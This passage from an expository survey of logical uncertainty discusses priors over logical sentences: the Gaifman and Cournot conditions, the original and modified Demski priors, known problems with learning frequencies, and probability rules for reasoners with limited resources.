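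Gaifman and Snir applied this to languages that combine arithmetic with facts about the world. For example, P(n) might mean that the nth toss of a coin lands heads. All their models contain the ordinary whole numbers, so the same arithmetic statements are true in each, and the models differ only in how the coin lands. Hutter and colleagues later extended the ideas to higher-order logic and looked for a single prior with all the properties they wanted.

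### The Gaifman condition

Let t1, t2, t3 and so on be all the names that the language can form for objects of some kind. A coherent assignment satisfies the *Gaifman condition* if, for every property F that the language can express,

P(for every x, F(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(t1) and F(t2) and … and F(tn)).

For whole numbers, the names 0, 1, 2 and so on are enough, since other names such as 3 + 5 and 2 × 4 stand for the same numbers.

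Coherence ensures that the left side is never more than the right, because a general claim implies each of its cases. But the left side is smaller if some weight lies on models in which every named object has F and an unnamed object lacks it. Hutter and colleagues call a model *separating* if it has no hidden exceptions of this kind. More exactly, whenever two functions that the language can name differ, they must differ for some argument that it can also name. (A property counts as a function whose values are "true" and "false".) If the language has countably many symbols, an assignment satisfies the Gaifman condition exactly when the non-separating models have total weight 0.

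The condition also makes a prior much easier to specify. Gaifman and Snir show that in their languages the probabilities of finite combinations of basic facts, such as "toss 1 lands heads and toss 2 lands tails", determine the probability of every other sentence. For example, if the coin is fair, the first n tosses all land tails with probability 2^(−n), which tends to 0 as n grows, so "some toss lands heads" must have probability 1.

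### Confirming a general law

Hutter and colleagues use the standard example of ravens. Suppose that we give probability 0.1 to the law that all ravens are black, and otherwise treat the colour of each raven as the toss of a fair coin. Then

P(first n ravens are black) = 0.1 + 0.9 · 2^(−n).

Since the law implies that the first n ravens are black, its probability after we have seen n black ravens is

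P(law given first n) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 · 2^(−n)).

The probability of the law given the observations is about 0.78 after five black ravens and 0.99 after ten, and it tends to 1. The Gaifman condition holds for this law because P(first n ravens are black) tends to 0.1, the law's prior probability.

If we move 0.2 of the weight from the coin to models in which every named raven is black but some nameless raven is white, P(first n ravens are black) becomes 0.3 + 0.7 · 2^(−n), which tends to 0.3. The law still starts at 0.1, but its probability can never go above 0.1/0.3, or 1/3. After ten black ravens it is about 0.333. Every named raven is black under both the law and the hidden-exception models, so observing black ravens cannot change the ratio of their probabilities.

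The law must also start with a positive probability. Suppose we treat every raven's colour as a fair coin toss and give no extra weight to the law. The next raven then has probability 1/2 of being black no matter how many black ones we have seen, and we remain certain that a non-black raven exists. Hutter and colleagues found no simple rule for assigning probabilities to individual ravens that would let us confirm every general law. They conclude that a prior has to take general sentences into account even if we only want to predict the next raven.

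Gaifman and Snir prove more broadly that, if we test a series of sentences that eventually distinguishes any two models, then with probability 1 the probability of each hypothesis tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. They point out that this is an "inner" justification, because "with probability 1" means according to the prior itself. Without further assumptions, we cannot say how long the learning will take.

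### The Cournot conditions

The nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot held that an event of probability zero, if we pick it out in advance, will not happen. Hutter and colleagues turn this around and require anything possible to have a positive probability. They give two versions:

- An assignment is *strongly Cournot* if every sentence that has a model gets a positive probability.
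- It is *Cournot* if every sentence that has a separating model gets a positive probability.

Gaifman and Snir call a prior dogmatic to the extent that it gives consistent sentences probability 0, since no evidence can raise a probability of 0.

In some languages, no prior can satisfy both the strong Cournot condition and the Gaifman condition. Hutter and colleagues give an example with a single name, a, and a single property, p. The sentence "a has p, but something does not" has a model with two objects, one called a that has p and one without a name that lacks it. The strong Cournot condition therefore requires the sentence to have a positive probability. But a is the only object with a name, so the Gaifman condition makes the sentence exactly as probable as the contradiction "a has p, but a does not", which has probability 0.

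The same conflict arises in arithmetic when we add the sentence "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA" to a finite set of axioms strong enough to check individual calculations. If PA is consistent, this combination has a model, but the number that encodes the proof is non-standard, meaning that it is not one of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each ordinary number, the axioms prove that it encodes no such proof. The Gaifman condition therefore gives the combination probability 0, while the strong Cournot condition requires a positive probability. The choice between the two conditions depends partly on whether a prior should give positive probability to statements that hold only in models with non-standard numbers.

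Hutter and colleagues keep the Gaifman condition but require only the weaker Cournot condition. They justify this choice by proving that an assignment can confirm every general law that has a separating model exactly when it satisfies both conditions. One part of the proof uses the fact that any sentence A is equivalent to the general law "for every x, A is true and x = x". An assignment that can confirm every law with a separating model must give each of those laws a positive probability, so it must also give a positive probability to every A that has a separating model.

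The result depends on which names the language contains. Many versions of higher-order logic have a description operator, which turns a phrase like "the only number that lacks F" into a name. Hutter and colleagues leave it out because it can name non-standard numbers. With the operator included, the Gaifman condition would require us to check those numbers as well, so observing the cases 0, 1, 2 and so on would no longer be enough to confirm a law.

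### Building the prior

Hutter and colleagues prove that a prior with both properties exists for any language with countably many symbols. The proof uses the nonconstructive prior described earlier, which is based on a list of all sentences that have a separating model and gives weight 1/(i(i + 1)) to a separating model chosen for the ith sentence. P(A) is the total weight of the chosen models in which A is true. Since 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), the weights after the first k add up to 1/(k + 1).

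P is coherent because it comes from a measure on models. It is Cournot because sentence i is true in its own model and so has probability at least 1/(i(i + 1)).

To see that P satisfies the Gaifman condition, suppose the first non-black raven in the second model is number 4, so the law "all ravens are black" is false in that model. The model's weight, 1/6, is included in P(first n ravens are black) for n up to 3, but not for larger n. Every chosen model in which the law is false has a named exception, so its weight is eventually excluded. Once n is large enough to exclude all such models among the first k, P(first n ravens are black) exceeds the probability of the law by at most 1/(k + 1). Since k can be as large as we like, the difference tends to 0 as n grows.

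This prior has a form of *dominance*, the property behind Solomonoff's error bound. It never gives a sentence less than 1/(i(i + 1)) of the probability that model i alone would give it. But while M dominates every source whose probabilities a program can calculate, the prior of Hutter and colleagues dominates whichever models were chosen, and these may be impossible to compute. Hutter and colleagues also prove that every Cournot prior is a weighted average of probability assignments, one for each sentence on the list, where each assignment makes its own sentence certain.

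The choice of models can also have effects that no amount of evidence removes. In a language about coin tosses, one person might choose a particular infinite sequence of tosses as the first model and give it a weight of 1/2. Another might choose models that never include this sequence. Both priors give positive probability to the same sentences, but the second gives the sequence itself probability 0, so it does not dominate the first. Gaifman and Snir prove that two priors converge to each other as evidence grows if they give probability 0 to the same sets of models. If the priors are definable in arithmetic, it is enough that they give probability 0 to the same sentences. We can't rely on this weaker condition here, because a prior that is Cournot and satisfies the Gaifman condition need not be definable in arithmetic.

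Hutter and colleagues also describe a way to build a prior without choosing whole models. The procedure goes through all the sentences in order and divides the probability of each combination of earlier answers between the next sentence being true and its being false. A combination with no separating model gets probability 0. Whenever a general law comes up, the next step concerns a particular named case, and on the branch where the law is false, all the probability goes to that case being an exception. This guarantees that the prior satisfies the Gaifman condition.

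The resulting prior isn't Cournot, because it gives probability 0 to the possibility that the law fails even though the chosen case fits it. A Cournot prior can be made by building a separate tree of answers for each sentence that has a separating model, making that sentence certain in its own tree, and averaging the trees.

### Extending partial beliefs

In practice we may already have probabilities for a few sentences and want to extend them to the rest. With n sentences there are 2^n combinations of true and false. Hutter and colleagues prove that a coherent extension exists exactly when we can give each combination a probability such that

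- the probabilities add up to 1,
- the combinations in which a sentence is true add up to the probability we gave it, and
- every combination that has no model gets 0.

If the extension also has to satisfy the Gaifman condition, every combination without a separating model must get 0.

When an extension exists, there are usually many. Suppose that we give A probability 0.8 and B probability 0.6. Coherence then allows "A and B" to have any probability from 0.4 to 0.6. Hutter and colleagues start from a prior ξ and choose the extension P that adds as little information to it as possible. They measure this by the relative entropy, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from ξ. For our n sentences it is the sum, over the combinations ψ, of

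P(ψ) · log(P(ψ)/ξ(ψ)).

If ξ gives each of the four combinations of A and B probability 1/4, the minimum is at P(A and B) = 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48. The other combinations get 0.32 for A alone, 0.12 for B alone and 0.08 for neither. A and B remain independent because they were independent under the prior and the new information is not about any connection between them.

For any other sentence C, the extension uses the prior's conditional probabilities:

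P(C) = the sum of P(ψ) · ξ(C given ψ) over the combinations ψ.

If ξ satisfies the Gaifman condition, so does P. If we are certain of all n sentences, only one combination is left and the method reduces to ordinary conditioning. We can therefore add a finite list of axioms by conditioning on them, provided that ξ gives them a positive joint probability, which is why ξ should be Cournot. P need not be Cournot, since it should give probability 0 to anything that contradicts the axioms.

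Checking whether our initial probabilities have a coherent extension can be difficult, because we have to know which combinations of sentences have models. Hutter and colleagues identify an easier case, where any two of the sentences are incompatible or one implies the other. An extension then exists if every contradiction has probability 0 and the probabilities of incompatible sentences never add up to more than the probability of a sentence they all imply. The two amounts must be equal if that sentence also implies that one of them is true. We still have to know which sentences imply which others to check these conditions.

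### Certainty about arithmetic

Suppose that a prior satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives the axioms of PA probability 1, and that every name for a number in the language is built up from 0 by adding 1, addition and multiplication. The prior must then give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. PA proves or refutes every checkable statement about particular numbers, so these statements all get probability 1 or 0. Now take a Π1 sentence, "for every x, F(x)". If every case is true, any finite number of them together have probability 1. The Gaifman condition sets the probability of the whole sentence to the limit of these probabilities, which is also 1. If some case is false, the sentence gets 0. The same argument works for sentences of the form "for some x", and then for Π2 sentences and beyond.

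The consistency of PA, for example, gets probability 1 if PA is consistent, although PA doesn't prove it. Gaifman and Snir's priors assign this probability from the start, since all their models contain the ordinary whole numbers. These priors express uncertainty only about the world, such as how a coin will land.

### How far these priors are from computation

No computation can converge to a coherent prior for PA that satisfies the Gaifman condition. If one did, we could guess that a sentence is true whenever the current estimate of its probability is above 1/2, and our guesses would eventually settle on the right answer for every Π2 sentence, which is impossible. An approximable coherent prior for PA, such as the Demski prior, must therefore violate the Gaifman condition. A theorem by Will Sawin and Abram Demski about Π1 and Π2 sentences shows that giving up this condition does not remove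 every problem.

Gaifman and Snir go further and show that no formula of arithmetic can define any of their priors on all sentences. Formulas of arithmetic can define the limits of computations, the limits of sequences of such limits, and so on for any finite number of levels. But Gaifman and Snir's priors give probability 1 to the true sentences of arithmetic and 0 to the false ones, so a formula that defined such a prior would also define arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this, because we could use it to construct a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true.

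Gaifman and Snir therefore measure the complexity of a prior by its values on finite combinations of basic facts, which determine all its other values. By this measure, the prior for a fair coin is *computable*, because any given outcome of n tosses has probability 2^(−n). When they call a prior "definable", they mean only that a formula defines these basic values.

Even in this weaker sense, no definable prior can avoid dogmatism completely. One example involves the sentence "for every n, toss n lands heads exactly when arithmetical sentence number n is true". We can write this as a single sentence by listing the rules for truth (for instance, "A and B" is true when A and B both are), and it is consistent because one possible sequence of tosses fits it. If a definable prior gave it a positive probability, arithmetical sentence n would be true exactly when the prior gave a positive probability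 to the tosses following this pattern and toss n landing heads. Gaifman and Snir show that a formula could define all these probabilities, so a formula could also define arithmetical truth, contrary to Tarski's theorem. Every definable prior therefore gives this consistent sentence probability 0.

Weaker requirements can be met by priors that are closer to computable. Using an argument like Putnam's, Gaifman and Snir show that for every computable prior there is a computable pattern of heads and tails that the prior can never confirm. However long the pattern has continued, the prior gives a probability of at most a little over 1/2 that the next toss will follow it. So every computable prior gives probability 0 to some consistent law of the form "for every x, a checkable fact about the tosses holds". If the language has symbols for properties of numbers but none for unknown functions, some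 approximable prior gives a positive probability to every consistent law of this form. Both results concern the probabilities of basic facts, so the approximable prior still has uncomputable probabilities for more complex sentences.

Hutter and colleagues outline an agent that could use their prior, but they call it "fictitious" because it cannot carry out many of the steps. They suggest a way to approximate the version built from trees. Suppose the trees have the weights 1/(i(i + 1)) and we want the probability of the tenth sentence to within 0.01. About a hundred trees are enough, since the rest have a total weight of about 0.01, and we need to follow each tree for only ten steps. That leaves finitely many questions about whether some sentence has a separating model, but no algorithm can answer every question of this kind. Hutter and colleagues hope that an incomplete or approximate method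 of answering them would still be useful, and they say the main challenge for future work is to find reasonable approximations.

I think this outline gives us much less than we have for M. A computation can approximate M from below, so it never overestimates M. With the trees, one wrong answer about a model can put probability on an impossible combination or take it away from a possible one, so an approximation could be too high or too low.

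### Unproved and undecidable sentences

None of this helps with sentences that have a proof or refutation nobody has found, because a coherent prior gives them probability 1 or 0. Suppose someone is certain of a finite set of axioms strong enough to compute the distant digit of pi, and gives "the digit is a 7" probability 0.1. No coherent extension of these beliefs exists, so the method for extending partial beliefs fails here, even though 0.1 is a reasonable probability for a digit nobody has computed.

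The priors are also less useful for undecidable sentences than one might expect, because the probabilities can depend on the choice of vocabulary as well as on the axioms. For the group axioms, suppose that the only basic name is for the identity element, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged. Every name built from it also stands for the identity, so the Gaifman condition gives "there is another element" probability 0, and all the weight goes to the group with one element. With more names, the prior can spread its weight over other groups.

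In arithmetic, someone who wants to be uncertain about the consistency of PA has to give up the Gaifman condition for the whole numbers. Suppose they give consistency probability 0.5. Checking individual numbers can't change this, because PA already proves that each number we check does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, checking even numbers can't change its probability either. Seeing black ravens can confirm that all ravens are black because the axioms leave the colour of each raven open, whereas the axioms of arithmetic already settle every case of Goldbach's conjecture.

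## Priors from theories built at random

In *prior over assertions*, a message to an online logic group, Demski (2009) considered a version of Solomonoff's prior whose hypotheses are statements in logic instead of programs. Logic can serve as a programming language if we use a proof search that eventually tries every possible proof. A set of axioms is then the program, and its output consists of theorems such as out(1,0) and out(2,1), meaning "bit 1 is 0" and "bit 2 is 1". Demski asked whether short sets of axioms would give the same prior as short programs.

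The difficulty is that axioms can produce a lot of output before we discover that they contradict each other. Demski compared this to a programming language with a "self-destruct" command that withdraws everything printed so far. When we approximate M, we only add weight, but with axioms we sometimes have to remove weight because we find a contradiction in a theory (a set of axioms with all its consequences) that we had already counted.

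The approximation still converges, because each theory gains its weight at most once and loses it at most once. For any N, the N shortest theories eventually all reach their final state. After that, the error is at most the total weight of the longer theories, which shrinks as N grows. Another member of the group guessed that the two priors were equivalent, since a fixed program could translate one language into the other. Demski replied that it wasn't clear how to translate contradictions.

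### Growing a theory one sentence at a time

In 2012 Demski proposed a prior that rejects contradictions as they arise. It needs some way of drawing sentences at random. Demski uses a simple grammar that picks one symbol after another with fixed probabilities, so short sentences are more likely than long ones. The theory then grows as follows:

1. Start with the chosen axioms, or with nothing.
2. Draw a sentence at random.
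3. Keep it if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue forever.

The *Demski prior* of a sentence S is the probability that the process ever keeps S.

With probability 1, the process keeps exactly one of S and "not S". It can't keep both, because they contradict each other. If S stays consistent with the growing theory forever, the process will eventually draw S and keep it. If S becomes inconsistent with the theory, the theory implies "not S", so the process will eventually draw "not S" and keep it.

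Coherence follows quickly. Nothing consistent can contradict a theorem, so the process eventually keeps every theorem, which therefore has probability 1. By the same reasoning, the process keeps everything that the growing theory implies. Now take any sentences A and B. A finished theory that contains A also contains either B or "not B", and so contains either "A and B" or "A and not B", but never both. Therefore

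P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

For example, suppose we start with the group axioms and draw only the sentences "the group has one element", "the group has two elements" and "the group has more than two elements", with weights in the ratio 4:2:1. Exactly one of them is true of any group, so the first draw rules out the other two, and the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. These add up to 1, whereas Fox's formula gave each sentence 1/2.

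Other sentences in the language change these numbers. If we can also draw the three negations, each with the same weight as the sentence it negates, the total weight is 14. The process keeps "the group has one element" if it draws that sentence first, which has probability 4/14. It may instead start with the negation of one of the other two sentences, which has probability 3/14 and leaves two equally likely possibilities. The total probability of one element is therefore 4/14 + 1.5/14 = 5.5/14, or about 0.39. The same calculation gives 0.32 for two elements and 0.29 for more than two. In the full prior, every sentence of the language has some influence, so we can't get the probabilities directly from the weights. But the definition covers all sentences at once, which avoids Squark's problem of taking a limit over growing finite sets.

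The process might draw any given sentence first, so a sentence that is consistent with the axioms has at least the probability that a single draw produces it. This makes the prior strongly Cournot. If we start from the axioms of PA, the prior therefore can't satisfy the Gaifman condition. Demski acknowledges that, as a result, the probability of a general law need not tend to 1 as we observe more cases of it.

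### Sampling with a limited search for contradictions

Nobody can carry out step 3 exactly, because no algorithm can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski gives a procedure that estimates P(A) by growing many theories and searching each one for contradictions for a limited time t:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Draw a sentence, add it to the list, and spend time t looking for a contradiction. If one turns up, remove the sentence again.
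3. Repeat step 2 until the list contains A or "not A", and record which.
4. Increase t by 1 and begin again with a new list.

The estimate is the proportion of runs that ended with A.

Every contradiction has a finite proof, so the chance that a run ends with an undetected contradiction in its list falls to zero as t rises. Runs without one follow the ideal process, so the probability that a run ends with A tends to P(A). The faulty early runs make up a shrinking share of the total.

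Demski mentions that the seventeenth-century mathematician Marin Mersenne thought 2^67 − 1 was prime. Nobody found its factors until 1903. To see how the estimate changes, suppose that we start each list with the axioms of PA and let A be "2^67 − 1 is prime". While t is too short to find the factors, runs end with A and with "not A" about equally often, so the estimate stays near 1/2. Once t is long enough, every run rejects A. If t becomes long enough after a million runs, the estimate is still about 0.05 after ten million, and it keeps falling towards the correct value of 0.

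For this sentence we know how long a search could take, because there are only finitely many possible factors to try. But for sentences in general, no program can calculate how long the shortest proof of a contradiction might be, so we can't rule out that a longer search would overturn the current estimate. The Demski prior is therefore *approximable*, but without a known margin of error.

A run of this procedure might also never end, because a list with a hidden contradiction can quickly refute both A and "not A", and the run can then keep neither. We could fix this by setting a time limit that increases with t and abandoning any run that exceeds it.

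Demski hoped that the approximations would model mathematical reasoning better than the prior itself, which is logically omniscient. If the proof of a sentence is too long to find in time t, the approximation treats the sentence like an undecidable one, so its probability depends on how well it fits the evidence. The probability of an unproved general law should then tend to rise as we check more cases. Demski adds that this can't be made precise without further assumptions about the approximation.

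### Comparison with priors over bit sequences

Demski encodes bit sequences in logic to compare this prior with Solomonoff's. One symbol names the whole sequence, and two others stand for adding a 0 or a 1 at the front. "The sequence begins with 0011" can then be written as a single logical sentence, and the probability the prior gives that sentence is its probability for those opening bits.

Demski conjectures that the result is equivalent, in a weak sense, to the *discard* prior, which drops a program altogether if it prints conflicting bits for the same location. The weak sense is *exponential dominance*. P1 exponentially dominates P2 if there are positive constants α and β such that, for every sequence x,

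P1(x) > α · P2(x)^β.

With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, if P2 assigns a sequence a probability of one thousandth, P1 must assign it more than one millionth. Reaching the same conclusion with P1 as with P2 takes at most a fixed extra amount of evidence under ordinary dominance, but may take a fixed multiple of the evidence under exponential dominance.

Each direction has an informal argument. A program can read random bits as sentences, search for their consequences, and print the bits that follow from them. If the sentences contradict each other, the program eventually prints conflicting bits, and the discard rule removes it. This is another form of the "self-destruct" command of 2009. In the other direction, sentences can describe any computation, but the description may need several symbols for each bit of the program. This multiplies the length by a constant, which raises the probability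 to a power, so Demski expects only exponential dominance. Demski considers the argument too informal to count as a proof.

### Drawing programs instead of sentences

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, describe a modified prior, which Demski helped to develop. They draw a random program, in the form of a Turing machine, instead of a sentence, and read its output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with everything kept so far, they keep it. Otherwise they discard all of it and draw another program. The proof of coherence is the same as before. A consistent sentence has a probability of at least 2^(−k), where k is the length in bits of a program that prints only that sentence.

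PA has infinitely many axioms because it includes a separate induction axiom for each property the language can express. A short program can list them all. If it is k bits long and we start without any axioms, the modified prior gives PA a probability of at least 2^(−k), since we could draw this program first. In the language of arithmetic, no finite and consistent list of sentences implies all the axioms of PA, so the original process would need infinitely many draws to collect them, and at any point it might draw the negation of an axiom before the axiom. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes this ability to give weight to infinite lists as the key advance. It looks for a similar improvement to a later prior due to Eisenstat.

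*Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better than the Original* argues that the modified process keeps its advantage even if a slightly richer language lets the original process draw the single sentence "everything that program T prints is true". The original process could then also draw "T prints something false". This sentence is consistent even if T prints only theorems, because it is true in some models where T prints a false sentence at a non-standard time, after all the ordinary ones. If the original process draws this sentence first, it must later reject "everything that T prints is true". In the modified version, only a contradiction with finitely many of the sentences that T actually prints can exclude T. If those sentences are all theorems, no such contradiction exists, and the process accepts T as soon as it draws T.

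The difference matters for approximations. At stage n of their approximation, Garrabrant and colleagues take 2^n random strings of 2^n bits, run each as a program for 2^n steps, and reject any output that leads to a contradiction by a proof of length at most 2^n. They calculate the probability that a sentence survives by going through every possible combination of strings. At n = 5, the 32 strings of 32 bits already have 2^1024 possible combinations, so the method is of theoretical interest only. Their check also rejects a list if some sentence and its negation would each produce a short contradiction with it, so a faulty list cannot exclude both.

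Suppose that a fast program prints one theorem after another, and that their proofs quickly become too long to find. As n grows, it becomes almost certain that one of the 2^n strings starts with this program. Any earlier output that contradicts the program's theorems will eventually fail the check, so the theorems survive. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove that the probability of the nth theorem at stage n tends to 1, even if the approximation has not yet found a proof. The original Demski prior has no such guarantee, because the same proof does not work for it.

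The modified prior also gives a clearer answer to Demski's question of 2009. *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* adds a new symbol to the language of PA for the bits of an unknown sequence. One of the programs that we might draw simulates Solomonoff's universal computer on random input and asserts each bit that the computer prints. If its code is c bits long, then for any finite sequence x,

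P(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M(x),

so the modified prior dominates M.

According to the post, M does not dominate the modified prior in return. Another program specifies that bit n of the sequence is 1 exactly when sentence n of arithmetic is true. The modified prior therefore gives positive probability to the event that the bits form a consistent completion of PA, but M gives this event probability zero. A commenter pointed out that M is only a semimeasure, so the comparison depends on how one extends M from finite sequences to such events, which the post does not specify.

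### Simple exceptions to a 90% rule

Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, reports a problem with the original Demski prior that Paul Christiano raised at a MIRI workshop. Suppose the axioms don't constrain a property Q, and we learn that exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100 have it. We then pick a number c in this range by some arbitrary calculation. Hahn multiplies pi by 7^(7^(7^7)), rounds down, and takes the remainder after dividing by 10^100. This calculation has no connection with Q, so Q(c) should have probability 0.9, but the prior gives it about 0.5.

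The reason is the order in which the process settles the cases. Suppose that it has kept the 90% statement and is equally likely to draw "n has Q" and "n does not have Q" for each number n. It then decides each case by what amounts to a fair coin toss, until 10^99 numbers lack Q. This takes about 2 · 10^99 cases, and the remaining 8 · 10^99 numbers must all have Q. If the process settled the numbers in a random order, each would have Q with probability

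0.2 · 0.5 + 0.8 · 1 = 0.9.

But the process tends to draw short sentences first. Most numbers in the range need about a hundred digits to write down, while c has a much shorter description. The process therefore almost always settles during the coin tosses whether c is an exception. This makes a number five times as likely to be an exception just because it is easy to describe.

The mistake might seem to be treating the 90% statement as an axiom instead of conditioning on it. To see the difference in a smaller case, suppose that fair coin tosses settle three sentences A, B and C in that order, and that we learn E, the statement that exactly one of them is true. If E is an axiom from the start, A gets probability 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. If we settle all three and then condition on E, each gets 1/3, which is more reasonable.

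However, conditioning does not remove the problem, because the process can also draw E itself. If it settles A first, then E, and then B and C, conditioning on E again gives A probability 1/2. In the 90% example, almost all the weight comes from runs in which the process drew the 90% statement, or something that implies it, before it settled most of the cases. The chance of 10^100 fair coin tosses giving exactly 90% heads is about 2^(−0.53 · 10^100), whereas the statement is short and much more likely to be drawn early.

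The figure of 0.5 is still an estimate, not a theorem. Some simple laws, such as "n has Q exactly when n is not divisible by 10", also imply the 90% statement, and conditioning on that statement makes them more probable. These laws would change the probability of Q(c) somewhat, but it isn't clear that they would bring it to 0.9.

Hahn nevertheless considered Demski's proposal the closest to satisfactory of those that existed, and listed several ideas for repairing it. The most promising was to condition instead on the statement that a number drawn at random, using the prior's own weighting toward short descriptions, has Q with probability 90%. This would constrain simple cases like c directly. But the language cannot refer to that weighting, so one would have to add new symbols and extend the definition of coherence to cover them. Another idea was to draw whole groups of sentences at once.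 Hahn considered none of these ideas finished.

### A coin that lands heads 30% of the time

The second problem is with the modified prior, and how serious the problem is depends on how we learn from evidence. We add a symbol for "flip n lands heads" to the language of PA and try to predict a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. The argument below assumes that we learn from the flips by adding each result to the axioms, so the process rejects any program that gets a flip wrong.

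Some programs predict every flip. Even if they guess heads with the right frequency of 30%, their chance of matching all the results so far falls by an average factor of 2^0.88 with each flip. (The 0.88 is the entropy of the coin in bits, −0.3 · log2(0.3) − 0.7 · log2(0.7).) After N flips, the surviving programs of this kind have a total weight of about 2^(−0.88N).

Other programs make their first prediction at flip N. They can't have made a mistake before then, so their weight depends only on how many bits it takes to specify N. In a proof about the modified prior, Garrabrant and colleagues specify N with a code of about 2 · log2(N) bits, which gives a weight of about 1/N^2.

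At N = 100, ignoring the fixed parts of both kinds of program, we get

- 2^(−88), or about 3 · 10^(−27), for programs that predicted every flip, and
- 1/10,000 for programs that begin at flip 100.

The late starters have more than 10^22 times as much weight, and the first 99 flips have no effect on their predictions. Those predictions determine the probability of the next flip, so it need not come close to 0.3, however many flips we observe.

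This was only a proof sketch, and its author pointed out a gap. The sketch compares programs that predict every flip with programs that predict none of the earlier flips, but it does not rule out that programs predicting only some of the earlier flips have enough weight to correct the result.

A later post, *Modified Demski Prior Problem*, withdrew the argument as originally stated, because it fails if we use Bayes' theorem instead of adding axioms. Bayes' theorem compares complete theories, which must settle every flip. If a late starter leaves the first 99 flips open, later draws must settle them, and those draws must match the results too. The chance of a match falls by about the same factor per flip as it does for the other theories. The late starters therefore keep roughly their initial 1/10,000 share of the weight, which is too little to matter.

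The dominance result confirms this, so the gap in the sketch does not matter when we use Bayes' theorem. The modified prior dominates M, so it satisfies Solomonoff's error bound with c added to the description length of the source. Its predictions for the coin therefore converge to 0.3 with probability 1.

The problem remains for unproved mathematical statements. If the sequence consists of the Benford sentences, about 30.1% of which should be true, the ideal prior gives each sentence probability 1 or 0, so conditioning on them changes nothing. Only the approximations give intermediate probabilities, and they exclude any program that contradicts a proof found so far. This is the same as adding the proved results to the axioms, so silent programs again have the advantage.

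*Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* conjectures that natural approximations fail to learn such frequencies for this reason. It credits Christiano with recognising this as the problem that machine learning researchers call "sleeping experts", where some forecasters make predictions only on some occasions. It also conjectures that the modified prior would succeed if, instead of assuming the axioms of PA, we conditioned on each theorem as we proved it. However, an unproved theorem would then no longer have probability 1 in the ideal prior.

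Garrabrant and colleagues reach a similar view using the example of the distant digit of pi. Their approximation assigns high probability to theorems that a fast program can list, but they see no reason to expect it to assign a 10% probability to the digit being a 7.

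## Probabilities for a reasoner with limited resources

The approximations to the Demski prior leave unproved theorems uncertain only because their search for contradictions stops early. The bottom-up approach includes such a limit in the problem from the start. After raising the problem of betting on a remote digit of pi, Savage asked whether his theory could account for the time and effort that thinking takes. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not show it. One difficulty is that deciding how long to think about a bet also takes thought.

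Most later proposals set out rules that a person's probabilities should obey when the person has worked out only some of the consequences of what they know. They don't address the resources that reasoning takes.

### Coherence with what one knows

*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 1967, reprinted 2012) relaxes the rule that P(A) can't be more than P(B) if A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the relaxed rule as applying only once the person has proved the implication. Hacking's reason is that someone can know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B, because they have never put the two together. He therefore replaces logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows, and applies the usual rules of probability to that.

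Suppose A implies B, but a bookmaker hasn't noticed. The bookmaker gives each statement probability 1/2 and treats them as independent. One ticket pays 1 if A is false and costs 0.50. Another pays 1 if A and B are both true and costs 0.25. Since A implies B, exactly one of these tickets pays, so a customer who buys both spends 0.75 and collects 1.

The standard theory counts this as irrational. But a customer could also learn from observation, not from a proof, that B is true if A is. This customer could make the same profit from the same two tickets, and nobody would call the bookmaker irrational for having less information. The cases differ because the second has a logically possible outcome, A true and B false, in which neither ticket pays. The bookmaker believes this outcome is possible in both cases and cannot tell the cases apart without finding the proof, which supports Hacking's change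 to the theory.

Some derivations of the probability rules from common sense seem to rule out this change. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, for example, required a reasoner to treat equivalent states of knowledge as equally plausible. If "equivalent" means logically equivalent, then "the axioms of arithmetic" and "the axioms of arithmetic, and 298 + 587 = 885" must have the same probability. If it means known to be equivalent, a person who hasn't done the sum can be unsure of the answer. Someone who adds by counting up from 298 may be certain that 298 + 100 = 398 but unsure that 298 + 101 = 399, because they haven't taken the next step yet.

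But Hacking's rule puts little constraint on which probabilities to choose. When the bookmaker learns that A implies B, he can drop "A and not B" and rescale the other three combinations, which gives A probability 1/3 and B probability 2/3. Leaving both at 1/2 would also satisfy the rule. Before the implication is proved, the rule requires nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what to do when we only suspect an implication, which is the usual situation with a conjecture.

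### Coherence within a finite set of sentences

Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004 with *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*. He limits the sentences a reasoner has to consider to a chosen finite set, and counts only proofs whose lines all belong to that set. Probabilities within the set obey the usual rules. A sentence with such a proof gets probability 1, and if such a proof leads from A to B, then P(A) can't be more than P(B).

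This avoids the argument that ruled out Fox's formula, which was that certainty passes from the axioms through each line of a proof to the theorem. If the set leaves out line 6 of a ten-line proof and contains no other proof of the theorem, the theorem can have probability below 1. For the distant digit of pi, the set might contain the ten sentences about the digit and a proof that exactly one of them is true, but not the enormous number of lines needed to compute the digit. Each of the ten sentences can then have probability 1/10.

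Gaifman's reasoner is still logically omniscient within the set. A proof may be hard to find in a set of a million sentences, but the reasoner must still give the theorem probability 1. Hacking's rule avoids this problem but requires a record of everything the person has proved, which is harder to specify than a set of sentences. Gaifman's probabilities can also change without any new observation, because adding one sentence to the set may complete a proof. He accepted this and argued that subjective probabilities shift with context.

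### Putting a number on incoherence

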